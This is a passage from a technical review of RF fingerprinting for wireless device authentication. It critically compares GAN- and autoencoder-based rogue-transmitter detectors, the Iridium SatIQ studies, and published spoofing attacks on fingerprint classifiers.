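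The one-versus-all network performed best. With ten trusted transmitters and 25 known rogues, it separated the trusted transmitters from 30 unseen ones with an average accuracy of 96.8%. The test gave equal weight to trusted and rogue signals, so guessing would score 50%. The detector of Dhakal and colleagues would score about 97% on the same measure, although the radios and recordings were different.

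Hanna and colleagues attribute the one-versus-all network's advantage to the larger number of examples that each output learns to reject. The output for one trusted transmitter trains against the other nine as well as the 25 known rogues, while the simple discriminator learns to reject only the 25. The one-versus-all network can therefore also train without any known rogues, but its average accuracy then stayed below 90%. Including known rogues in training clearly helped, even though the rogues in the test were different radios.

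The larger study, *Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization* (Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric, 2020), covered 163 transmitters and five days of recording. With ten trusted transmitters and 50 known rogues, accuracy was 98% on the days used for training but 80% on a different day. Nearly all the decline came from false alarms, in which trusted transmitters were classified as rogues, while detection of rogues hardly changed. If detection stayed near 98%, an accuracy of 80% implies a false-alarm rate of about 38%. At that rate, if 1% of signals were adversarial, only about one alarm in 40 would be correct.

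Training on several days of recordings reduced the false alarms. If changes in the trusted devices cause most of the errors, this seems a better use of effort than adding more rogue radios.

In the larger study, accuracy also depended on which radios the researchers chose. Different random selections changed the median accuracy by up to nine percentage points, even with the same design and number of trusted transmitters. Retraining on the same selection had a smaller effect. Dhakal and colleagues reported only one division of their ten radios, so another division could have produced a noticeably different result.

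The largest one-versus-all network was the best at identifying trusted transmitters but worse than some smaller networks at rejecting unknown ones. Hanna and colleagues suggest that each of its outputs had enough capacity to memorise the other transmitters in the training set, so it did not learn what was distinctive about its own.

Autoencoders were the most accurate option for three trusted transmitters, but they became less accurate as the number grew. An autoencoder trained on many transmitters learns to reconstruct WiFi signals in general, including those from unfamiliar transmitters.

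*Device Authentication Codes based on RF Fingerprinting using Deep Learning* describes a related problem with radios of the same model. Bassey, Li and Qian left one of six ZigBee sensors out of training and found that no single threshold on the autoencoder's reconstruction error could identify the excluded sensor. They instead used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare each sensor's distribution of errors with the others'. The distributions differed clearly between sensors, but comparing a sensor with itself gave a statistic of exactly zero, which two separate recordings would almost never produce. They therefore appear to have compared each recording with itself, so the result does not show how often a new recording from a trusted sensor would cause a false alarm.

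### A GAN trained on pictures of the signal

A 2021 experiment tested GAN discriminators on real rogue hardware. It used 54 ZigBee modules of the same type and converted their signals into images called differential constellation trace figures.

To make an image, the receiver multiplies each complex I/Q point by the complex conjugate of a point a short time later. This turns the steady rotation from carrier frequency offset into a fixed angle, equal to the rotation during the delay. For example, an offset of 10,000 hertz and a delay of one microsecond give an angle of 3.6 degrees. The receiver plots 20,000 of these products as a small greyscale image with two bright patches. I/Q imbalance, DC offset and carrier frequency offset change the position and shape of these patches.

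The researchers trained a GAN on images from one trusted module at a time, without any rogue images, and kept the discriminator. They set its threshold at the lowest score it gave to a batch of the trusted module's images. A module passed if more than 70% of its images reached the threshold. They chose 70% by balancing errors on trusted and rogue modules, so rogue recordings influenced the design.

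At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, a single discriminator rejected a little over 70% of the rogues. The researchers then trained several discriminators for each trusted module and accepted a sender only if all of them accepted it. Two discriminators rejected over 90% of the rogues, and five rejected about 95%.

If each discriminator missed a random 30% of rogues, two would both miss 9% and five would all miss only 0.2%. The actual result is close to that for two discriminators but much worse for five. Apparently, nearly all the discriminators miss some of the same rogues. Requiring agreement also caused more false alarms. With five discriminators, eight of the 54 modules had their own signals accepted less than 90% of the time, and a few were almost always rejected.

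At low signal-to-noise ratios, the images blurred and the discriminators accepted nearly every signal, including those from rogue radios. At 15 decibels, detecting 90% of the rogues required more than 20 discriminators.

The results also became much worse when the receiver trusted several modules, because a rogue needed to resemble only one of them. If a rogue had a 5% chance of passing the discriminators for each trusted module, independently of the others, about 40% of rogues would be accepted by a receiver that trusted ten modules. The researchers tested up to five trusted modules, and the results worsened even faster than this kind of calculation predicts. A receiver could avoid the problem by using only the discriminators for the module that the sender claims to be.

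The researchers report recording about 400,000 samples from each module, enough for 20 separate images, but they used 225 images per module. If both figures are right, the images must overlap or repeat. Trusted images in the test would then share samples with the training images, which would make false alarms look rarer than they are.

### Weaker signals and familiar models

In a newer test, detection depended strongly on the rogue's device model and the signal-to-noise ratio. In *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues used ten trusted LoRa devices, five each of two models. Two of the five rogues were the same models as the trusted devices, and three were other models. The detector combined an autoencoder with a classifier and did not use a GAN.

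The researchers tried to remove the channel's effect before training. They mapped each signal's frequencies over time and divided each column of the map by the one before it. The channel barely changes in the few microseconds between columns, so it multiplies both by nearly the same amount and cancels out. They recorded the training signals from one metre away and added simulated noise and fading. They then tested the devices at four locations around a lecture theatre.

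| Signal-to-noise ratio | AUROC, rogues of a trusted model | AUROC, rogues of other models | Trusted devices named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 decibels | 0.985–0.996 | 0.997–1.000 | 100% |
| 30–40 decibels | 0.812–0.958 | 0.975–0.991 | 99.1% |
| 20–30 decibels | 0.725–0.735 | 0.840–0.915 | 91.1% |
| 10–20 decibels | 0.557–0.581 | 0.682–0.701 | 66.3% |

The detector was almost perfect against every rogue at signal-to-noise ratios above 40 decibels, but at 10 to 20 decibels it was little better than chance against rogues of the same model as a trusted radio. Noise alone can explain much of this decline, although the locations also had different channels. When Ma and colleagues added artificial noise to signals recorded at one metre, AUROC for one of these rogues fell from 0.987 at 40 decibels to 0.566 at 10 decibels.

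The results also show that testing with very few rogues can make an unreliable detector look flawless. At the location with the strongest signals, an alternative detector that used the network's largest raw score had an AUROC of 1.000 against one rogue and 0.152 against another. The second rogue therefore looked more trustworthy than the trusted devices in about 85% of comparisons.

GAN-based methods can perform poorly on unknown devices. *GAN-RXA* (2023) describes one for fingerprinting across different receivers that had an AUROC of only 0.63 with six known and four unseen transmitters.

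### Counterfeits or real rogues

Known rogues improved the WiFi detectors, so the practical question is whether a GAN can provide a benefit that a few spare radios cannot. Karunaratne, Hanna and Cabric (2021) provide the closest evidence in *Open Set RF Fingerprinting using Generative Outlier Augmentation*. They generated artificial rogue signals with autoencoders instead of GANs, using recordings from 71 WiFi transmitters and the one-versus-all design.

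In one method, an autoencoder compresses each trusted signal into a short list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The researchers find the smallest ellipsoid that contains all these points, choose random points in a thin shell around it, and convert them back into signals. These artificial signals should be close to the trusted ones but outside their region, much like the "complement" counterfeits that Dai and colleagues recommend.

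Adding 7,500 of these signals to the training data improved accuracy by more than 15% when there were few trusted transmitters. The benefit shrank as the number of trusted transmitters increased, probably because the one-versus-all network already had more real signals to reject.

Karunaratne and colleagues call this method "blind" because its training data contain no rogue signals. However, they chose the shell's thickness based on accuracy on the test rogues, so the method used information about them. A second method, which doesn't need that choice, searches for signals that are close to a trusted one but that a classifier places in the rogue class. Its gains were similar, but it took 30 times as long to generate 1,000 signals.

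Generating artificial signals from the recordings of 5 to 25 real rogues also improved accuracy. Beyond a certain number of them, there was almost no further benefit, because a small set of rogues contains limited information about other radios.

These results show that using artificial signals is better than using no rogue examples when few transmitters are trusted. Karunaratne and colleagues also conclude that artificial signals can replace real known rogues, but the results don't establish this because they did not compare the two with the same trusted transmitters.

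Real rogue recordings can also mislead a designer if they cover too few conditions. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tested detectors on recordings from four cellular base stations. Three were known to the network, and the fourth was the rogue. They tuned one detector's seven settings on the rogue's signals from the second day, then tested it on the rogue's signals from the first. Its AUROC was 0.450, worse than guessing, even though the rogue was the same base station. The settings probably fit the second day's recordings too closely.

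They then tuned the same detector without any rogue recordings, by training extra networks with some of the known classes left out and using those classes as stand-ins for rogues. The AUROC rose to 0.932. When they instead tuned on the first day and tested on the second, the two approaches were almost equal, at 0.757 and 0.758. Leaving out known devices requires neither a GAN nor additional radios, so a GAN should have to outperform this method as well.

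None of these experiments fairly compared GAN counterfeits with real rogue radios as training examples. A fair comparison would train the same network on the same trusted radios with different rogue examples: none, GAN counterfeits, a few real rogues, and both together. It would then measure how well each version detects other real rogues at a fixed false-alarm rate. The test rogues would include radios of the same models as the trusted ones, and the test recordings would come from a later day and cover several noise levels. For now, a designer who can obtain several spare radios has better evidence for training with them than with GAN counterfeits, because Hanna and colleagues measured the benefit of spare radios on real transmitters that were not used in training.

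A first step could use existing recordings. Dhakal and colleagues trained a GAN discriminator on their seven trusted radios and recorded 3,984 frames from two real rogues, but they do not report testing the discriminator on those frames. Such a test would show how a gate like RFAL's performs against real rogue hardware.

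## Tests on large collections of recorded signals

Most of the laboratory tests covered a small number of radios over a few hours or days. Two public collections are much larger. One holds 1.7 million satellite messages recorded over 40 days, and the other holds 10 million WiFi packets from 174 transmitters and 41 receivers. Researchers can use them to measure how well a detector works over weeks of changing conditions, with transmitters added after training, and with a replacement receiver. Neither collection contains attacks, so researchers have had to create their own or treat some ordinary transmitters as rogues.

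### Forty days of satellite messages

For *Watch This Space*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2023) recorded signals from the Iridium constellation on a rooftop in Oxford. Iridium has 66 communications satellites with 48 transmitters each, all built to the same hardware design. Their signals travel hundreds of kilometres, and the noise and fading change as each satellite passes overhead. Many older satellites have no cryptography and cannot receive an update, so fingerprinting at the ground station is one of the few defences their operators could add.

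The researchers kept only one type of message, which names the satellite and transmitter that sent it. They gave the network only the header, whose bits are the same in every message, so the network could not identify a satellite from the message's content. An earlier system, *PAST-AI* (2020), identified Iridium satellites from 589 hours of recordings with about 85% accuracy. It needed large batches of consecutive messages, so a single forged message could go undetected. *Authentication and Secure Communication in Satellite Systems* (Smailes, 2025) also examined whether an uneven mix of message bits had skewed its results.

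Smailes and colleagues recorded 25 million I/Q pairs a second, or 1,000 for each symbol. A receiver needs far fewer to decode a message, but the extra samples show how the signal moves from one symbol to the next, where hardware distortions can appear. The researchers discarded messages that did not decode correctly because they had no reliable label, so the tests leave out the noisiest signals.

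### Distance instead of a class

The system they trained, called SatIQ, has no output for each satellite. An encoder network reduces a message header to a list of numbers, which serves as its fingerprint. SatIQ then compares this fingerprint with those of stored messages from the transmitter that the new message claims to come from. For fingerprints u and v, the distance is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

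The distance is 0 if the two fingerprints point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. If the stored fingerprint is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.3, SatIQ accepts a new message with fingerprint (0.8, 0.6), which is at a distance of 0.2, and rejects one with fingerprint (0, 1), which is at a distance of 1. A softmax classifier would have to assign each message to some satellite.

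Training uses groups of three messages: a reference a, another message p from the same transmitter, and a message n from a different one. The loss is

max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α, 0)

where α is the margin by which the different transmitter should be further away. If the distances are 0.2 and 0.5 and α is 0.4, the loss is 0.1, and training continues to adjust the encoder. Once the gap reaches 0.4, the loss is zero. A second network must also reconstruct the header from the fingerprint, which encourages the encoder to keep useful detail.

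This design checks the claimed identity directly, unlike the basic filter-and-identifier arrangement. An operator can also add a new satellite by storing a few of its messages, without retraining the network.

SatIQ was not good at telling the satellites apart. With one stored message for comparison, the AUROC was 0.627, and averaging the distance to 16 stored messages raised it to 0.698. It would therefore be a weak defence against one Iridium satellite posing as another. The researchers consider that attack unrealistic and concentrate on attackers on the ground.

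### Replays sent over a cable

The researchers created an attack by recording Iridium messages and replaying them from an SDR through a cable into the receiver. The cable favoured the attacker because the replayed signals avoided the noise and fading of a radio link.

SatIQ detected these replays much better than it separated satellites. AUROC was 0.788 with one stored message and 0.946 with 32. The equal error rate was 12.0%, meaning that at one threshold SatIQ accepted 12.0% of attacks and rejected 12.0% of trusted messages.

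| False-alarm rate | Replays detected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 18% |

An Iridium phone call involves about 11 packets a second, so a 10% false-alarm rate would mean about one false alarm a second. The researchers suggest averaging the results over a whole session. That should help, but messages from one satellite pass share much of the same channel, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

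The long recording period also allowed a test on messages received 16 days after the training period. AUROC for separating satellites was 0.580 with the old stored messages and 0.615 with fresh ones. In another test, the researchers left 50 transmitters out of training. AUROC was 0.587 for those transmitters and 0.637 for the others.

More data appears to have solved much of this. *SatIQ* (2025), a journal article by the same team, used 10.29 million messages and found that performance held up over time without retraining and did not drop for new transmitters. The equal error rate against attacks was 7.2%.

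### Attacks on SatIQ

In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) used the 1.7 million Iridium messages to test SatIQ against attackers who design their signals to defeat it. The original system relied partly on the cost of the radio an attacker would need, which had to be fast enough to reproduce the fine detail in its recordings. Smailes and colleagues point out that a $440 SDR can work at the same sample rate.

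One SDR transmitted the attack signals to another, either through a cable alone or through a channel emulator, a device that adds realistic fading and reflections. The emulator reproduced two channels, a rural one with a clear line of sight and a dense urban one without.

A jamming signal designed to disrupt the fingerprint made SatIQ reject half of genuine messages with only about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the power of the satellite's signal. In earlier tests, random noise had to be about half as powerful as the satellite's signal to do the same. The designed signal also worked on messages not used to create it, and the attacker did not have to match the satellite's phase. However, designing it required access to SatIQ's internal weights or a good substitute for them.

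The researchers also poisoned the stored messages. They assumed a receiver that replaces a stored message whenever it accepts a new one that differs from it by more than a set amount. They then computed a sequence of messages, each close enough to the previous one for SatIQ to accept, until the stored fingerprint matched a different transmitter. Making SatIQ accept both the attacker and the original satellite was harder, and this attack failed when the acceptance threshold was below about 0.3. The researchers did not transmit any of these waveforms, so it is unclear whether an ordinary SDR could reproduce them accurately enough.

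Replacing SatIQ's stored messages with fresh ones improved its accuracy, but automatic replacement makes the poisoning possible. The researchers suggest replacing messages only at times the operator chooses, or picking the new ones at random from recent traffic.

### A generator that starts with a real message

For spoofing, Smailes and colleagues trained a GAN. Its generator takes a genuine message header and calculates a correction to add to it, rather than building a counterfeit from random numbers. The corrected header then goes through the hardware loop. The correction is meant to cancel in advance the distortions from the attacker's radio and the channel, so that the header looks genuine on arrival.

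The discriminator turns each header into a fingerprint and measures distance the same way SatIQ does. Its training pushes the distance between a genuine header and its counterfeit towards 1, and between two genuine headers towards 0. The generator's training reduces the distance between a genuine header and its counterfeit. Neither network uses SatIQ, so the attacker does not need a copy of it.

The table gives SatIQ's equal error rate against simple replays and against replays corrected by the generator. A higher rate is better for the attacker, and 50% means SatIQ does no better than guessing.

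| Channel | Simple replay | Corrected replay |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Rural, line of sight | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Dense urban, no line of sight | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The correction helped most in the rural channel, where it removed much of the evidence SatIQ had been using. Over the cable, simple replays were already hard to detect. In the urban channel, reflections dominated the signal, and the generator could not consistently cancel them.

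### Using the discriminator as a detector

The researchers then tested the discriminator as a defence against simple replays from the SDRs used in training, from other SDRs of the same model, and from the original SatIQ experiment, which had used a different SDR model.

| Source of the replays | Discriminator's equal error rate | SatIQ's equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| SDRs used in training, urban channel | 0.37% | 26.4% |
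| Other SDRs of the same model, urban channel | 0.42% | Not reported |
| Original SatIQ experiment, one stored message | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Original SatIQ experiment, 16 stored messages | 15.9% | 7.7% |

The discriminator was almost perfect against new radios of a model included in its training, and results for the rural channel were nearly the same. This is the best evidence so far that a GAN's discriminator can detect real hardware it wasn't trained on. It still performed well above chance against a radio model absent from its training, but SatIQ, using 16 stored messages, made about half as many errors.

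In use, this difference would greatly affect the share of alarms that were correct. If 10 messages in 10,000 were replays, about one alarm in five would be correct with both error rates at 0.42%, but only about one in 190 with both at 15.9%.

A difference between receivers may have made the first test easier. The genuine messages came from the receiver in Oxford, a USRP N210. The replays were recordings from that receiver sent through the loop, which ended in a different model, a USRP X300. The discriminator could have learned to recognise the X300's distortions. Using other SDRs of the same model would not reveal this problem. In a real attack, the same receiver would record both the genuine messages and the replays.

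The original SatIQ experiment did not have this problem because its replays were sent into the fingerprinting system's own receiver. The 15.9% rate is therefore probably a better guide to real use than 0.42%. A fairer version of the new test would place the defender's receiver at the end of the loop.

The researchers also say that the method works with training data from only one legitimate transmitter. This makes sense in principle, because the discriminator learns by comparing genuine messages with versions that have passed through an SDR, and a single satellite can supply the genuine messages. SatIQ needs many satellites because it learns by comparing them with one another. Training on one transmitter would help operators that have only one satellite. However, the researchers do not report separate error rates for a discriminator trained this way, so the effect of using so little variety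 is unknown.

For the same reason, the discriminator is not designed to identify satellites. Its training does not teach it to separate the fingerprints of two genuine transmitters. An operator with several satellites would also need SatIQ or another identifier. The researchers also suggest giving the GAN the transmitter's identity as an input.

### Why it may work on unfamiliar radios

The one-feature example showed that a discriminator can miss rogues that differ from the counterfeits its generator makes. The results on new SDRs are consistent with this, because the design makes the counterfeits resemble real replays.

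The generator in *SATversary* starts with a genuine recording that already contains the message, channel effects, receiver distortion and noise, whereas Roy and colleagues' generator had to imitate everything from scratch. The counterfeit differs from that recording only in the correction and in what the hardware loop adds, so the discriminator has fewer irrelevant clues to learn from.

The hardware also limits what the generator can produce, because the corrected signal still passes through a real transmitter's converter, filters and amplifier. In the notation used earlier, p_g is then close to the distribution of signals from a real rogue transmitter of that model. The discriminator has therefore had plenty of training on signals like those from a second SDR of the same model. Signals from a different model may be less like the training signals, which would explain the much higher error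 rate on the original SatIQ replays.

The varied channels may also have helped. The discriminator that did best on the original replays had trained with the urban channel, where changing reflections make it harder to rely on one fixed pattern. The researchers chose this discriminator after comparing results on those same replays, so the 15.9% rate may be slightly optimistic.

It is less clear how much the generator contributed, because the researchers did not report testing a discriminator trained on simple, uncorrected replays. The hardware loop is in effect a known rogue radio, and Hanna and colleagues had already found that training on known rogues improves detection of other rogues. If simple replays worked equally well, a defender could keep the loop and leave out the GAN.

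The reported error rates also don't cover an attacker who adapts to the new detector. All the replays given to the discriminator were uncorrected, and no new generator was trained against the finished discriminator. Smailes and colleagues recommend training with several types of SDR before the method is used in practice. That seems the most useful next step, since the largest measured weakness was against a different SDR model.

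### Making features independent of the receiver

A change of receiver can also make trusted transmitters look unfamiliar. *GAN-RXA* reports an example from WiSig, the large WiFi collection. A network that learned ten transmitters from one receiver's recordings identified them with only 43.6% accuracy on two other receivers, even though the signals had already been corrected for channel effects.

GAN-RXA addresses this in two stages. In the first, a feature extractor learns from signals sent by 40 transmitters and recorded by 25 receivers. A classifier uses the features to identify the transmitter, while a discriminator uses them to predict which receiver made the recording. The extractor learns to make the transmitter easy to identify and the receiver hard to predict.

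The loss for the second goal is an average of

exp((ŷ − z)²) − 1

over all the receivers. Here ŷ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to a receiver, and z is that receiver's share of the training data. With 25 equally common receivers, z is 0.04. If the discriminator is certain that one receiver made the recording, the term for that receiver is about 1.51. If it assigns 4% to every receiver, all the terms are zero, because the features reveal nothing about the receiver.

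The extractor's total loss also includes the ordinary transmitter-classification loss. Without that term, the extractor could defeat the discriminator by removing all information, including the fingerprint. Despite its name, GAN-RXA has no generator to produce fake signals. It uses only the competition between networks, so its results do not show whether a GAN can separate trusted from adversarial signals.

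In the second stage, a defender records a new set of transmitters with one receiver and trains a small classifier on the extracted features. The classifier then works on other receivers without further training. The researchers used different transmitters, receivers and days for the two stages, tested on a fourth day, and averaged the results over five random selections of devices. This is a much stricter test than randomly splitting the recordings from one session.

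| Method | Accuracy with ten known transmitters | AUROC for unknown transmitters |
|---|---|---|
| No first stage | 43.6% | 0.50 |
| First stage without the discriminator | 63.1% | 0.56 |
| GAN-RXA | 68.1% | 0.63 |

Training on many receivers raised identification accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, and the adversarial part added another 5. GAN-RXA with one receiver in the second stage did better than a network trained directly on recordings from five receivers, and about as well as one trained on ten. Accuracy was slightly lower when the test receivers were of a model not used in training.

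The system remained poor at detecting unknown transmitters, as the researchers acknowledge. An AUROC of 0.63 corresponds to detecting about 29% of unknown transmitters at a 15% false-alarm rate, if the scores of known and unknown transmitters are normally distributed with the same spread. The adversarial training was more useful for identifying the transmitters of accepted signals, where it raised accuracy from 70.1% to 81.5% at a 15% false-alarm rate.

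Changing the receiver can harm identification less than detection. If a new receiver shifts all the features by a similar amount, each signal may still be closest to the correct transmitter's class. But the shift also moves every trusted signal away from its position in training, so a threshold set on the old receiver may reject it. Loosening the threshold to compensate also admits more rogue transmitters.

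### Generating features instead of signals

*Leveraging AI Approaches for Robust Wireless Security*, Wang's doctoral thesis at the University of Padua, proposes a different design called Triad-GAN. Its generator takes random numbers and a transmitter's label and produces artificial features for that transmitter. An extractor calculates features from real signals, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the real features from the artificial ones. Because the generator never gets a label for the receiver, Wang expects adversarial training to favour features that depend only on the transmitter.

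The training objective does not guarantee that the discriminator will remove the receiver's influence from the features. If a transmitter's real features vary from one receiver to another, a good generator could learn to reproduce that variation from its random input. Training would then not push the discriminator to remove it. GAN-RXA pursues the same goal more clearly by penalising receiver information directly.

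Triad-GAN nevertheless performed well on new receivers. It identified ten WiSig transmitters with 84.4% accuracy on two receivers absent from training, which Wang compares with 68.1% for GAN-RXA. That comparison gives Triad-GAN a large advantage, because it learned the ten test transmitters from recordings by 26 receivers, whereas GAN-RXA had recordings of its test transmitters from only one. A separate WiSig test with ten transmitters offers a fairer comparison, with Triad-GAN reaching about 83% and an ordinary network with access to the same receivers about 73%.

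Tests on LoRa devices suggest that a defender who can borrow a few different receivers for training may gain much of the GAN's benefit without using one. When all five training receivers were of the same inexpensive type, Triad-GAN outperformed an ordinary network by more than 20 percentage points on several other receiver models. Training on five different types made both methods more reliable and narrowed the gap between them.

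### Unknown transmitters and a stricter threshold

Wang's OS-TriadGAN adds a confidence threshold to reject unknown transmitters. To make the network less overconfident, it uses softmax with temperature, as Dhakal and colleagues did, and label smoothing. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct transmitter slightly below 100% and divides the remainder among the others. The threshold is the value that gives the best F1 score on a validation set containing some known rogues.

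For the LoRa test, Wang used 30 trusted devices and 15 rogues of the same product series, with different rogues for setting the threshold and for testing. OS-TriadGAN was 96.9% accurate, compared with 93.9% for the best alternative. This is encouraging, because rogues of the same product series are hard to separate. However, the reported precision (90.3%), recall (89.4%) and F1 score (92.8%) are inconsistent, because an F1 score cannot be higher than both precision and recall. At least one of the three must be wrong, so the detection rate is uncertain.

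On WiSig recordings from a single day, the system reached 96.1% accuracy with 26 trusted transmitters and two rogues. If every device supplied the same number of test signals, a system that accepted every signal and identified the trusted transmitters almost perfectly would score about 92%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how many rogue signals the system rejected.

These tests also leave out the problem Triad-GAN was meant to solve. The LoRa recordings for OS-TriadGAN came from one receiver in a fixed indoor position, and the WiSig test did not reserve any receivers for testing. The high accuracy therefore does not contradict GAN-RXA's poor result, which came from testing unknown transmitters on unfamiliar receivers. WiSig has enough devices and recording days to repeat that harder test with OS-TriadGAN and many more than two rogue transmitters. The repeated test could also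 report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

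## Attackers that learn to imitate a trusted transmitter

Most rogue transmitters in the laboratory and recorded tests did not try to imitate another device. An attacker that adjusts its signals until they pass for a trusted device's is a harder test. Receivers have accepted anywhere from almost none to almost all of these imitations, depending mainly on what the attacker can observe and whether the receiver's designers prepared it for imitation. Many designers did not prepare for it. Feng and Sehatbakhsh (2025) surveyed device fingerprinting in *To See or Not to See* and found that few studies of radio signals considered spoofing.

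### Three levels of access

Albousayri and Hamdaoui describe three levels of access that an attacker might have:

- With full access, the attacker has both the victim's receiver and its classifier.
- With limited access, the attacker can record signals through the victim's receiver but cannot use the classifier, so it trains a substitute.
- With no access, the attacker has to record the trusted devices with its own receiver, which adds different distortions and is in a different place.

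They also distinguish direct injection from transmission over the air. In direct injection, which most earlier studies used, researchers feed the counterfeit samples straight into the classifier. This favours the attacker because the samples avoid distortion by the attacker's transmitter, the channel and the victim's receiver.

### A simulated attacker with its own receiver

Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu introduced GAN-based spoofing in *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing* (2019) and extended it to radios with several antennas in 2020. Their attacker has no access to the victim's receiver or classifier. Its transmitter trains the generator, and its own receiver trains the discriminator on signals that have passed through a simulated channel.

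The victim's classifier learned to separate one trusted transmitter from others that sent random signals. It wrongly rejected 7.3% of trusted signals, and it accepted 7.9% of random signals, 36.2% of replayed signals and 76.2% of the GAN's signals. Extra antennas at the receiver helped, mostly against the GAN.

| Receiver's antennas | Replays accepted | GAN signals accepted | GAN signals accepted, attacker with four antennas |
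|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.2% | 76.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 64.8% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 63.2% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 33.2% | 62.0% | 81.2% |

The second antenna provided most of the benefit, and an attacker with four antennas more than cancelled it.

The attacker also did worse if it moved after training. When it trained 10 units from the trusted transmitter, its success rate fell from 76.2% to 65.2% after it moved 1 unit further away, and to 61.0% after it moved 5 units. When it trained 5 units further away instead, it succeeded 75.6% of the time from there, so most of the loss came from outdated training. At 10 units further away, training at the new position did not help (54.6%, compared with 56.2% without it), probably because distance and limited power were the main obstacles.

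The attacker's receiver was initially almost next to the victim's, which would be hard to arrange in practice. When Shi and colleagues moved it to various points up to 10 units away, the attack's success rate ranged from 60.6% to 97.8% and did not fall steadily with distance. Keeping strangers away from the victim's receiver would not have been a reliable defence in this simulation.

The 76.2% figure is for a classifier that had never trained on replays or GAN signals. The simulation also included only one hardware trait, a phase shift, so it is better evidence about imitating a channel and that shift than about copying a full hardware fingerprint.

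### Learning from accept-or-reject decisions

Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric's *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack* studies an attacker that doesn't fit any of the three levels. The attacker needs no recordings of trusted devices, but it receives the victim's decision on every signal it sends. It uses those decisions to learn small changes to its signal, within a limit that keeps the message readable.

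In simulations with ten trusted transmitters, the receiver at first accepted fewer than 10% of the attacker's signals, except on the noisiest realistic channel. After the attacker had trained, the receiver accepted nearly all of them at signal-to-noise ratios of 20 decibels or more. The researchers then repeated the test over the air with eight ADALM-PLUTO radios (six trusted transmitters, one attacker and one receiver). The results followed the same trend, and the attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time when the conditions and the permitted distortion were favourable.

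In one simulated case, the attack needed about 25,600 decisions from the receiver, or one every 3.4 seconds for a day. If the receiver answered only 100 attempts a day from senders it did not recognise, collecting that many decisions would take 256 days. However, an attacker could get around a limit on each sender by changing its identifier, and a strict limit could lock out a trusted device whose identifier the attacker had used.

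The learned signals fooled a particular kind of classifier but did not reproduce a trusted fingerprint. An attack trained on one detector also succeeded 99.9% of the time against a second detector of the same design, but between 45% and 55% of the time against four detectors of two other designs. Another attack, trained on the second detector, succeeded between 22% and 89% of the time against those four.

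A receiver could therefore require several different designs to agree. If the errors of those four detectors were independent, all four would accept only about 7% of the first attack's signals. The errors would probably overlap, since the discriminators in the ZigBee image experiment often missed the same rogues. The attacker could also train on the combined decision.

The attacker in the radio test used the same model of SDR as the trusted transmitters. Reising, Tyler and colleagues point out in *Improved RF Fingerprint-based Identity Verification* (2024) that this makes imitation easier, because radios of the same model have the most similar fingerprints. This setup is also unrealistic if the trusted devices are ordinary consumer products.

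### An accomplice that knows the classifier

In a colluding attack, an accomplice's receiver listens to both the attacker and the target transmitter and reports how their signals differ. *Colluding RF Fingerprint Impersonation Attack Based on Generative Adversarial Network* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used these reports to train a GAN and fooled the victim in simulations with changing fading. A later study reports a success rate of over 90%. The attack assumes that if the accomplice cannot tell the two signals apart, the victim cannot either. This assumption often fails when the accomplice and the victim are in different places, because each signal reaches them through different channels.

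That later study, *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave the accomplice the victim's own classifier and method of extracting features. The features, designed to cancel the channel's effects, are the logarithm of the signal's power at each frequency minus the average over all frequencies. Against ten simulated devices, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time under most conditions. When both receivers used raw I/Q samples instead, the victim classified the counterfeits almost at random.

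Features that make a receiver reliable in new places can therefore also make an imitation work there. But they did not fully protect the imitation from changes in the channel. On two of the simulated channels, its success rate fell to 0.2% and 12.4% when there was no direct path between the radios. This may be because subtracting one average removes a loss that affects all frequencies equally, but not fading that affects some frequencies more than others. Such fading would be a poor defence because it might also prevent the receiver from recognising trusted devices.

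A GAN performed poorly in this study. Its discriminator learned to reject the counterfeits so quickly that the generator stopped improving, a problem that Arjovsky and Bottou analysed. The victim consistently mistook the GAN's signals for those of a trusted device other than the intended one. A receiver that admits any trusted device would still have accepted them, but one that checks the claimed identity would have rejected them. The successful attack used a variational autoencoder, a generative network that trains on reconstruction error and needs no discriminator.

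*Intrusion Into RF Fingerprint Authorized Wireless Communications With Generative-Adversarial-Network-Based Attackers* (Deng, Chen and Chen, 2025) adds a model of power-amplifier distortion to the generator, which makes the GAN's imitations more physically realistic. Albousayri and Hamdaoui note that this attack also assumes full access to the victim's classifier, so it represents a well-informed insider better than an outsider.

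### Bluetooth devices and an outsider

The strongest evidence about an outside attacker comes from Albousayri and Hamdaoui, who tested 31 Bluetooth boards of one model. The victim's receiver and the attacker's radio were separate USRP B210s. The attack estimates eight properties of a target's signal, including its carrier frequency offset, I/Q imbalance and DC offset, and reproduces them in a new message of the attacker's choice.

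With 12 enrolled devices and direct injection, the victim's classifier identified more than 97% of counterfeits as the intended target at all three levels of access, compared with 8.3% expected from guessing. The figure for the lowest level of access is an average over pairings of seven versions of the victim's classifier with seven substitutes trained by the attacker, so it does not depend on a single training run.

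Other attacks depended much more on access. The 2025 colluding method performed very well with full access but failed with limited or no access. A generic perturbation reached about 63% with full access but corrupted 14.6% of the message's bits. High success rates from full-access tests can therefore greatly overstate the danger from an outsider.

The researchers then sent their counterfeits to the victim's receiver through a cable and over the air. They tested wireless transmission over a clear path of 1.5 metres, the same distance with a metal reflector in the way, and 7 metres in a room with many reflections. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 38 decibels over the cable to between 9 and 13 decibels at 7 metres, and the attack became less successful as the ratio fell. Correcting for distortions added during transmission raised success by up to 20% and brought it close to the direct-injection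 results.

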